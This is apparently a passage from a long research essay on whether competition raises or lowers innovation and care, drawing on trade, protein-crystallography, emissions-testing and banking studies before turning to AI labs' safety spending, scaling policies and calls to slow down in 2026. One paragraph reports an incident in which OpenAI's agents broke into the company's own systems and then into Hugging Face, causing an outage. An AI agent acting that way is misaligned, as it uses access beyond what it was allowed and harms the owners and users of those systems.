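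The data cover 5,161 domestic establishments in 180 narrowly defined industries. The measure of entry was the share of an industry's workers employed at newly built foreign plants. Distance from the frontier was an industry's productivity relative to the same industry in the United States. About a fifth of the observations were less than 3.5% behind the American level, and another fifth were at least 50% behind.

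Foreign firms may prefer to enter industries where the local firms are weak. As in the 2005 study, the researchers used the Single Market programme, privatisations and competition rulings to isolate entry that happened for other reasons. They then estimated how the productivity growth of domestic establishments changes when foreign entry rises by one standard deviation, which is half a percentage point of employment.

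| Industry's distance from the American frontier | Change in annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Near (10th percentile) | +2.0 percentage points |
| Median | +0.7 percentage points |
| Far (90th percentile) | −0.6 percentage points |

These effects are large, since productivity growth in the sample averaged about 1% a year. All three numbers come from one equation that assumes the effect of entry changes linearly with distance, so the data do not separately establish the loss in distant industries. But Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted industries into groups, and also in separate patent data for 174 firms. The patent data are useful because productivity can rise without innovation, for instance if a firm copies the newcomer or closes its worst plant.

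The proposed mechanism resembles the escape-competition effect, but the pressure comes from an advanced entrant that threatens to take a firm's whole market. In the growth model, the pressure comes from a permanent rival that is already level. A firm near the frontier can survive entry by innovating, so the threat gives it a reason to do more research. A firm far behind would lose to the entrant even if its research succeeded, so it does less.

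New domestic firms had no detectable effect on productivity or patents. This fits the mechanism, because most of them are small and unlikely to threaten an established company with better technology. Productivity might also have risen because established companies learned from the foreign entrants. The firms furthest behind gained the least, which counts against this explanation because they had the most to learn, though they may also have been the least able to use what they saw.

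The study's main weakness as evidence about close races is that it measures the distance between a British industry and its American counterpart, not between rival firms. Two British firms could be exactly level with each other and still count as distant because their industry is far behind America's. The results were stronger among firms that were probably leaders in their own industries, which suggests that a firm's own position matters too.

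### Chinese imports in Europe and America

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its share of all imports into the United States and twelve European countries rose from 5.7% in 2000 to 12.4% in 2007. Economists saw this as a sudden increase in competition that Western firms had not caused.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed 8,480 European firms that had patented at least once. When China's share of imports in an industry rose by ten percentage points over five years, firms in that industry took out about 3.2% more patents. After allowing for separate trends in each industry, the figure fell to 1.9% and was only marginally significant. Firms more exposed to Chinese imports also bought more computers per worker and became more productive.

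China's exports may grow fastest where European technology is changing for other reasons. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used the end of import quotas on textiles and clothing, which dated back to the 1950s. The quotas covered 77% of cotton fabric products but only 2% of wool fabric products, for reasons unlikely to be related to innovation fifty years later. Imports of the affected products from China rose by 240% on average once the quotas ended.

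Firms with few patents or low productivity also shrank and closed much faster under Chinese competition than more advanced firms did. This difference by distance from the frontier is in jobs and survival, not in research.

The finding on patents is now in doubt. In *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"* (2020), Campbell and Mau found several coding errors in an important check of the patent results. After they corrected the errors, Chinese competition had no statistically significant relationship with patents. They also noted in an earlier version of the critique, *Trade Induced Technological Change* (2020), that average patents per firm fell by 94% both among the firms most exposed to China and among firms that were not exposed.

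The other patent results use the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding one distorts comparisons between firms that patent a lot and firms that patent a little. If two firms both halve their patents, one from ten to five and the other from two to one, the first shows a fall of 45% on this measure and the second a fall of 33%. Bloom and colleagues note that the industries with the toughest quotas were low-tech ones with fewer patents to begin with. When patents are falling everywhere, these industries can seem to hold up better than others even if Chinese competition has no effect on them.

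Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Shu found in 2020 that competition from Chinese imports reduced innovation among American manufacturers, as measured by patents. Akcigit and Melitz report that firms that were initially less profitable and less capital-intensive accounted for most of the fall. Firms above the median in profitability, capital intensity or output per worker showed no significant change.

Griffith and Van Reenen, one of whom co-wrote the European study, suggest that the inverted U can explain why the European and American results differ. They argue that European markets were more regulated and fragmented in the 1990s, so Chinese competition moved Europe up the rising side of the curve, while America was already on the falling side. They also report that the American study's method still gives a positive result when applied to European data, so method doesn't explain the difference.

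That is possible, but it assumes that both continents lie on one curve, which nobody has measured. Gelman's reanalysis suggests caution about assuming a common curve even for industries within one country. If the critics of the European patent results are right, the American and European findings may also conflict much less than they seem to. The discouragement of followers explains why weaker American firms cut back and stronger ones did not, which the curve does not explain.

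The American results support only half of the theory, though. The escape-competition effect would lead us to expect strong firms to patent more in response to Chinese competition, but they did not. A likely reason is that Chinese manufacturers at the time were behind the best American ones and so put little pressure on them to innovate.

### Competition from above and below

A mid-market firm can face new competition from better firms or from worse ones. *Looking Backward, Innovating Forward* (Lim, Trefler and Yu, 2022) tested whether the difference matters, using data on Chinese exporters from 2000 to 2006. Its example is mobile phones, with Apple in the top tier, Xiaomi in the middle and Tecno at the bottom.

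If more firms crowd into the top tier, Xiaomi has less to gain by moving up, so it should innovate less. If more firms crowd into the bottom tier, some of them may soon reach the middle tier, so Xiaomi should innovate more to leave it before they arrive. Lim and colleagues estimated the tier of each Chinese exporter from its prices and sales and found both effects in a combined measure of research spending, patents and sales of new products. New entrants had a much larger effect than tougher competition from firms already in a tier.

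This helps explain why studies of "more competition" disagree. The same number of new rivals can encourage or discourage innovation at a firm, depending on whether they are ahead of or behind it. For an AI lab in second place, a stronger leader and a fast-improving third lab would both count as more competition, but this evidence suggests that one would increase the lab's research and the other would reduce it.

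Other studies of trade find a similar difference between strong and weak firms. According to Akcigit and Melitz, Chinese companies that faced more foreign competition after 2001 innovated more, but the increase came mainly from the more productive ones. When French exporters gained access to larger foreign markets, they patented more, and again the increase came mostly from the more productive firms. The French finding is less direct evidence about competition, because a larger market offers more sales as well as more rivals.

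### Intel, hard disks and cartels

The personal computer processor industry is the one most like the two-firm models. Intel and AMD competed in it for decades, with Intel usually ahead. In 2011, Goettler and Gordon estimated a detailed model of this market from industry data, then simulated the market without AMD. Griffith and Van Reenen report that Intel innovated about 4% more as a monopolist in the simulation. Akcigit and Melitz describe this result as a fall in Intel's innovation after AMD entered the market, but Goettler and Gordon simulated the monopoly rather than observing it.

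The result depends on processors lasting for years. A monopolist that has already sold a processor to everyone must improve it to sell another, so without AMD, Intel would have been competing with its own old products. Customers were still better off with AMD in the market, because prices were lower. An AI model that customers rent by the month doesn't create the same pressure, since the lab gets paid again whether or not it has improved the model. There is little reason to expect the 4% to apply to AI labs.

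Hard disk makers behaved more as Arrow predicted. Igami studied the industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms innovated less than newcomers, despite having lower costs, because new products would have displaced their existing ones. Igami and Uetake later studied the years from 1996 to 2016 and found that innovation rose as the number of firms increased from one to three, but the effect was unclear above three. Griffith and Van Reenen describe this result as a rise to a plateau instead of an inverted U. The result concerns the number of firms, which the British curve does not measure.

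Cartels are the most direct test of the growth model, which represents weak competition as collusion between tied firms. Kang examined every cartel that American authorities had prosecuted and found that members innovated more while the cartel lasted than after the authorities broke it up. If the members were close rivals, this is the opposite of the escape-competition effect. Kang attributes it to the extra profit, which let firms pay for research they could not otherwise have financed. The growth model leaves out such limits on financing, and where they exist, collusion could increase research even among tied firms. By contrast, innovation increased substantially after the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T.

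### The curve or the split

The split by distance from the frontier has better support than the curve. Several research teams have found the split in different countries, with different kinds of competition and different measures of who is ahead. The curve appears in only some datasets, its peak shifts depending on how profit is measured, and in the British data it depends on assuming the same shape across 17 industries. The curve is also the less robust prediction in the growth model, and it did not appear in the Zurich experiment.

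The evidence is stronger for discouragement than for escape. Weak firms cut back in the American data, and British industries far from the frontier did worse when foreign firms entered. Strong firms clearly sped up only in the British entry study and among Chinese companies. Griffith and Van Reenen describe an exception to discouragement in Spanish research, where tougher competition went with more innovation, possibly because lagging firms had to innovate to avoid bankruptcy. A lagging AI lab whose investors are about to withdraw might react the same way.

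These studies classify firms by productivity, profit or quality, and the distances are large. None of them compares two firms that are level with two that are a step apart. An industry in the British entry study could be 50% less productive than its American counterpart. On that scale, every leading AI lab is near the frontier, including one that is a year behind. The data therefore suggest that a serious new competitor would make the leading labs work harder and the weakest ones give up, but they cannot show whether two labs that are exactly level do more research than two that are six months apart.

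## Industry data on competition, care and quality

Patents and research budgets measure how much firms innovate, but not how carefully they work. A firm that doubled its patents by skipping half its tests would look like a success in any of the industry studies so far. To learn whether competition makes people careless, we need a field where researchers can measure quality separately from speed or sales.

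### Racing to publish a protein structure

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model that fits the data. The result goes into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them and how many of the model's angles are physically implausible. These scores measure the quality of the scientist's work, regardless of the protein's importance. The archive also records the dates of the X-ray experiment and the finished model, so Hill and Stein could measure the time between them.

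Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had already submitted the same or nearly the same protein by the time the archive released the winner's version. That happened for about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories. But scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so Hill and Stein relied mainly on how promising each project looked in advance. They used facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive.

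Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than projects at the 10th. Scientists spent less time on these promising projects and produced worse results, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Comparison | Time saved, in months | Loss of quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Allowing for the size of the protein | 2.3 | 0.61 |
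| Within one senior scientist's projects | 1.5 (not significant) | 0.49 |
| Relative to groups that care less about being first | 4.3 | 0.39 |

Allowing for a protein's size, a good predictor of how hard it is to solve, barely changes the result, so any extra difficulty in solving important proteins probably doesn't explain it. Most of the gap also remains when Hill and Stein compare projects by the same scientist, so careless scientists preferring fashionable proteins could explain only part of it.

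The last row of the table, which compares ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive, is the most convincing. The publicly funded groups publish 19% of their structures in journals, against 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they have less reason to fear a rival. Both did equally good work on unpromising proteins, but on promising ones the publicly funded groups took slightly longer while the ordinary laboratories hurried. A protein's difficulty should affect everyone's quality, so Hill and Stein subtract the publicly funded groups' fall in quality from that of the ordinary laboratories and attribute the rest to competition. The comparison is imperfect because the publicly funded groups also have larger teams and choose simpler proteins.

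Structures that were actually in a race took five months less than others but were no worse in quality, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, because the data record only the rivals who actually competed. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. A difference in competition as large as the one between these two groups is associated with about two months' less work and a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations.

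However, noise can't be the whole explanation, because it should shrink the time and quality estimates in the same proportion. The comparison of human proteins instead multiplies the time estimate by 12 and the quality estimate by several hundred. Perhaps stronger laboratories end up in races, which would hide the loss of quality, or perhaps human proteins yield worse structures for some other reason.

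Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, about a tenth of those they had contacted. They asked some to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that almost certainly no one was. Those who imagined a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but scored only 3.4% lower on the survey's index of these checks. Surveys of other sciences gave similar results. These are stated intentions, and people may not admit to planning careless work. If the answers are honest, competition shortens the work much more than it reduces the number of checks. An AI lab under pressure might likewise run every test on its list but give its staff less time to investigate the results.

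Scientists eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to rushed work by solving the same proteins again. But a better structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI lab can also fix many faults after it releases a model, but a fix would come too late if the fault had already caused a catastrophe.

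### When customers want less care

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price of a test, but a garage can still attract customers by being lenient, because a failed car may need expensive repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars fail, this is equivalent to about one in eighty failures becoming a pass. The first rival probably had about three times this effect.

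Bennett and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of cheating by comparing cars on which it would be easier or harder. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, which leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks for cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one for newer cars, so the trick works better on older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had no effect on newer ones. But this comparison covers all model years, not just those near the cutoff, and older cars also fail more often, which gives garages more chances to be lenient by any method.

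Rivals also had no clear effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. This supports the idea that garages become lenient because they fear losing customers.

Another, less reassuring check involves garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals should make no difference to these garages. Bennett and colleagues found that they did not become more lenient, and take this as support for their theory. But their estimates imply that the pass rate at these garages was 0.8 percentage points lower for each extra garage nearby, a difference nine times as large as the one at ordinary garages. Districts with many garages must therefore differ from those with few in some way that the analysis misses. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency.

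They also describe new garages as leading a race to the bottom, which overstates their results. Each nearby rival raises a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. But without rivals, a new garage's pass rate is about one percentage point lower, so it becomes the more lenient of the two only when it has at least five rivals nearby, and the average garage has 1.6.

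Having more rivals does not necessarily lead to more misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new entrants by specialising. Garages that all sell the same test at the same price can do little to specialise.

The closest parallel in AI would be a market in private safety audits. If labs chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors might compete by finding fewer problems. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors to labs.

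### When customers want more care

In the earlier model of clean products, a firm escapes competition by developing a cleaner product that buyers will pay more for. New York's garages can escape it in a similar way, by being lenient. Competition gives a firm more reason to offer whatever its customers value, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 7,060 firms with car-related patents, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They counted patents for technologies such as electric and hydrogen cars as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. Surveys in 25 countries measured how willing people were to pay for a better environment. They estimated each firm's exposure to these attitudes by giving more weight to countries where it had previously filed more patents. They measured competition by the profit margins of firms outside each firm's own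 narrow sector, so that its own inventions wouldn't distort the measure.

At an average level of competition, clean patents grew 16% more than dirty ones when buyers' environmental concern rose by one standard deviation. When competition was also one standard deviation tougher, the difference was 20%. Competition had almost no effect by itself, so it helped only in combination with buyers' concern.

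The extra four points are modest, since competition rose by only 0.08 standard deviations on average over the decade. In the preferred estimate, about two thirds of the difference comes from slower growth in dirty patents, but in a separate analysis by firm and country, most of it comes from clean patents. Safety's share of AI research could similarly rise because labs cut other research while safety spending stayed the same.

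Fuel prices and regulation affected the share of clean patents far more than competition did. The share rose by about 35 percentage points between the two periods. According to the paper's estimates, higher fuel prices explain about 21 points and environmental policy most of the rest. Changes in attitudes and competition together lowered the share by about one point, because people in most of the countries became less willing to pay to protect the environment.

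The study is also limited because its surveys asked citizens about taxes and prices in general, not car buyers about cars. Its patent data measure only what firms invented, and a firm can invent an electric car while selling more petrol ones.

### When thin profits leave less to lose

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz argued that competition lowers a bank's future profits, so the bank has less to lose from a gamble that might ruin it. Banks can therefore become less careful even without a race to be first or customers who want them to take less care. If this were competition's only effect, more competition would always mean more risk.

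The economists Martinez-Miera and Repullo argue that competition generally has a U-shaped effect on the risk of bank failure, first lowering it and then raising it. Competition forces banks to charge less interest. Borrowers who pay less interest have less reason to take big risks, so fewer default. But the bank also earns less from the borrowers who do repay, and it needs that income to cover its losses.

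A hypothetical example shows how both effects can produce a U-shaped curve. A bank survives a bad year if its interest income, after costs, covers its loan losses.

| Competition | Income to cover losses, $ million | Losses in a bad year, $ million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 70 | Fails |
| Moderate | 40 | 35 | Survives |
| Tough | 10 | 25 | Fails |

From weak to moderate competition, losses fall by more than income. From moderate to tough competition, income falls by more than losses.

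This result is theoretical, and the falling part of the U depends on lower prices making customers safer, which is specific to lending. A cheaper AI model gives its users no similar reason to be careful and may lead them to use it more. An AI lab would therefore probably face only the effect of lower profits.

*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks respond to thinner margins by choosing safer loans, but the model also implies that a large rise in competition can reduce their incentive to build up equity as a buffer against losses. In an AI lab, the equivalent buffer would be money and time kept in reserve for a problem that appears late in testing. A lab might improve its tests while losing the ability to delay a release when a model fails one, and this would not show up in its safety budget.

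### What separates the cases

Competition's effect on care seems to depend on what buyers can see, what they want, who suffers the harm and how much being first is worth. The last two rows of the table apply these factors to AI, and their predictions are judgements rather than findings.

| Kind of care | Can buyers see it? | Do they want it? | Who bears most of the harm? | Does being first pay? | Effect of more competition |
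|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate protein structures | Mostly | Yes | Later researchers | Yes | Less care |
| Strict emissions tests | They see only the result | No | The public | No | Probably less care |
| Clean car technology | Mostly | Some do | The public | Somewhat | More care where buyers want it |
| Sound bank lending | Rarely | Insured depositors have little reason to | Depositors or their insurers | No | Disputed |
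| Preventing everyday AI errors | Yes, through use | Yes | Customers | Somewhat | Probably more care, unless labs rush |
| Preventing AI catastrophes | Hardly | Few would pay for it | The public | Perhaps decisively | Probably less care without regulation |

Visibility helps only if someone can act on what they see, as customers can when a model gives wrong answers and they switch to another. They can't easily tell whether a lab spent two days or two months checking if the model could help someone build a weapon. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms that committed misconduct later did worse in their markets, but significantly so only when they faced competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. These findings are encouraging, but customers can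 punish misconduct only after they learn of it.

Buyers may also dislike some safety measures even when they can see them. A model that refuses dangerous requests sometimes refuses harmless ones too, and a user who wants help with a cyberattack is in a similar position to a driver with a dirty car. Competition for these users would favour weaker safeguards. Large companies that could face lawsuits or bad publicity may want stronger safeguards, so labs that sell to different customers might respond to competition differently.

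The effect of competition seems to depend more on what customers want than on who bears the harm. Pollution harms the public in both the New York study and the study of car makers, but competition seems to have opposite effects because many drivers want to pass a test, while some car buyers want a cleaner car. A catastrophe caused by AI would also fall mostly on the public, though the lab would suffer too, unlike a garage that passes a dirty car.

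In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that races to publish a protein structure are not winner-take-all. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Scientists who feared a rival still hurried to publish. AI labs might therefore rush even when several of them share the market.

In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, scientists spend less time on a project when they expect a rival to have started at about the same time, because each further week carries a higher risk of losing. Hill and Stein tested the effect of having a rival, not of the gap between rivals, so their data don't confirm this prediction. But the reasoning applies to AI labs racing to be first. A lab with a six-month lead can spend an extra month on testing and remain first, while a lab that is level with its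 rival may fall behind if it does the same.

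## How closely matched AI labs have behaved

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and no lab seems to have a secure lead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked an OpenAI model second on its Intelligence Index in November. Positions can shift within a few months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had a difficult third quarter, when its models did worse in practical use relative to its rivals'.

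The race is close, but competition is not at its toughest. In the growth model, tied firms facing the toughest competition lose money until one of them pulls ahead, but Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in that weak quarter, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. If Anthropic tests too little, the reason is more likely a shortage of time or chips than of money.

### How many months apart

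The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The exact gap depends on the test and on which closed model is used for comparison.

Jack Clark's *Import AI 468* reports results from a test of how well AI models can train other models. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 42.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 44.3%. On an earlier version of the test, Anthropic's models had improved by about two points a month between September 2025 and March 2026, so the 1.6-point gap represents less than a month of progress. But Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's best model. Fable 5, which was not tested on the newer version, beat even the later Opus 5 by almost eight points on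 the earlier one. GLM 5.2 could easily have been several months behind Fable 5.

Rankings also leave out models that labs haven't released. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. If two labs are level but one holds its best model back for six months, it will look six months behind to the public. A hidden lead could also make two labs look level when one is far ahead.

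The US government has also influenced when labs release models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. During those weeks, a public ranking partly reflected what officials would allow, and a lab that waited for permission could look more cautious than it was.

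Pretraining loss may eventually help compare labs. It measures how well a raw model compresses text, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two labs' losses are comparable only if both labs measured them on the same text, and the curves don't include what a model learns in later training.

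### What labs spend on safety

No consistent public series exists for any leading lab's safety staff, computing power or testing time. The available figures come from single dates and measure different things.

The most useful figure comes from a snapshot that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. That total excludes computing used for other purposes, such as serving customers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

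The table combines these two figures, on the assumption that the July week was typical and that computing costs the same whatever Anthropic uses it for.

| Research's share of all computing | Safety computing, $ billion a year | Safety's share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.0% |
| 80% | 1.9 | 4.8% |

Safety spending has almost certainly risen since 2023, because the safety part alone in every row is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill that year, $433 million. We don't know whether safety's share has risen, because the data cover only one week. A lab whose total spending grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's has been doing, can halve safety's share and still double the amount it spends on safety. In every row, the share is also below the 5% of all computing that Gan assumed in his model of racing labs.

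It is harder to judge whether labs are doing enough safety work. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, based on an assessment by the evaluation group METR. If safety knowledge still accumulated at the earlier rate, Anthropic would gain about half as much of it with each advance in capability. AI may be speeding up safety research too, but nobody has published a measure of that.

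METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how rivalry limits what outsiders can learn. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A lab with no close rival would have less reason to do this, although it might still cite security.

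OpenAI's best-known figure is the 20% or so that safety monitoring adds to the compute needed to run its models. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute and may or may not include monitoring, so the two numbers do not show that OpenAI spends more. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) also reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

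OpenAI's spending followed an accident in which its agents broke into the company's own systems and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That fits the assumption that a lab spends on safety to protect its business. But monitoring may also pay for itself by preventing disruptions like the outage the agents had caused on a server that OpenAI's researchers relied on. We would need to know what other labs spent on monitoring before and after July to separate the effect of the accident from a general increase across labs.

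How much OpenAI gave up is also disputed. Clark relays Mowshowitz's inference that OpenAI kept training the model involved instead of returning to a version from before the break-in, which would have set it back months. Clark had no inside information about this, and he co-founded Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

Testing time is the only item that can be roughly compared over time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI's lead was much clearer when it released GPT-4 in early 2023, so the change fits the prediction that a lab tests less as rivals draw level. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to more efficient, partly automated testing. More frequent releases with smaller changes could also justify shorter tests. To choose between these explanations, we would need separate counts of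 automated and human testing hours for each release.

### Outside gradings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer edition and that Anthropic came first, leading in five of the six areas. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) adds that the whole industry fell short on "existential" threats.

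Anthropic is at the front of a close race and still has the best grades, so the closeness of a race doesn't fully determine how a lab behaves. Anthropic's legal form may be one reason for its grades. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes a company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust matters much, because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

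Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but the leading labs were close to each other throughout, so the review can't show whether they would have kept the protocols in a less even race. Weak regulation could also explain the change. If the index's experts applied the same standard every six months, its grades could at least show whether labs weaken their practices when a rival catches up.

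The grades cover practices and documents, while Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how models behave. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses trick prompts to try to get models to answer harmful requests. A model has to refuse these while still answering harmless ones. The index is meant to help customers choose, so it could give tied labs a reason to compete on this kind of safety. It doesn't cover things customers can't see, such as whether a lab monitors its own agents, and it began only in December 2026.

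### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment in February and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

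Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. For the industry, it recommends a higher standard, under which a developer must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic promises to meet that standard only if it has a clear lead or is confident that the other relevant developers are meeting it too.

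Anthropic has promised in writing that if it is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release for as long as the safety argument requires. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has therefore committed to doing more for safety when it is ahead than when it is tied, which is what the growth model predicts if safety slows research.

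Anthropic treats a large lead as spare time that it can use for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the opposite happens at moderate levels of danger, where a leader slows down only if its lead is small. Both can be right about the same lab only if the lab's promises differ from what would maximise its profits.

The commitment may rarely apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress in AI capabilities has doubled for reasons that probably include automated research. AP's report that development is twice as fast does not establish whether the second condition is met, because Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, not last year's rate. Clear evidence that no rival is close will also be scarce while labs hide their best models,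 and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose the same dangers anyway. A close race makes this argument easier to use. If Anthropic relies on the argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the trust must all approve it.

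In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The clause doesn't depend on the size of OpenAI's lead, so in principle a single reckless follower could prompt a lab far ahead of it to lower its own safeguards.

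None of these clauses shows that a lab has cut its safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. On that view, the old promise had little effect, so dropping it changed little. We could test this by comparing how long Anthropic delayed models for safety reasons before and after February 2026. We could also compare companies, since GovAI counts eleven others with similar frameworks.

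### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that labs would slow capability research until safety research and institutions caught up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

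These statements fit the models in which evenly matched labs hold back if each can see the other doing so. But a lab can make them without giving anything up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A lab would say these things if it wanted everyone to slow down but feared being the only one, or if it had no intention of slowing down and wanted to sound responsible.

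Critics see a different motive and warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established firms. Their suspicion is hard to dismiss, because an agreement to limit the pace of development would raise profits and reduce research, as collusion between evenly matched firms does, even if the labs agreed only because they feared disaster.

Data on how the labs used the computing power they freed would be more revealing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a lab cuts capability research from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They propose that labs log every job they run and publish the totals by type of use. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if labs tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing, the totals would be accurate enough to verify a fall from 66% to 20%,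 but not to detect changes in safety work, which uses less than 6% of Anthropic's computing.

Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and that each lab not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Published loss curves might at least let a lab notice sooner that a rival was moving faster than the limits allow.

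There is no sign of a slowdown so far. METR assessed Anthropic in October and found faster development, but this was only a month after Amodei's call and no agreement was in force, so the finding doesn't show that the call was insincere. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated. If labs do coordinate, the useful comparison will be between those inside and outside the agreement, before and after it starts.

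### The White House accord

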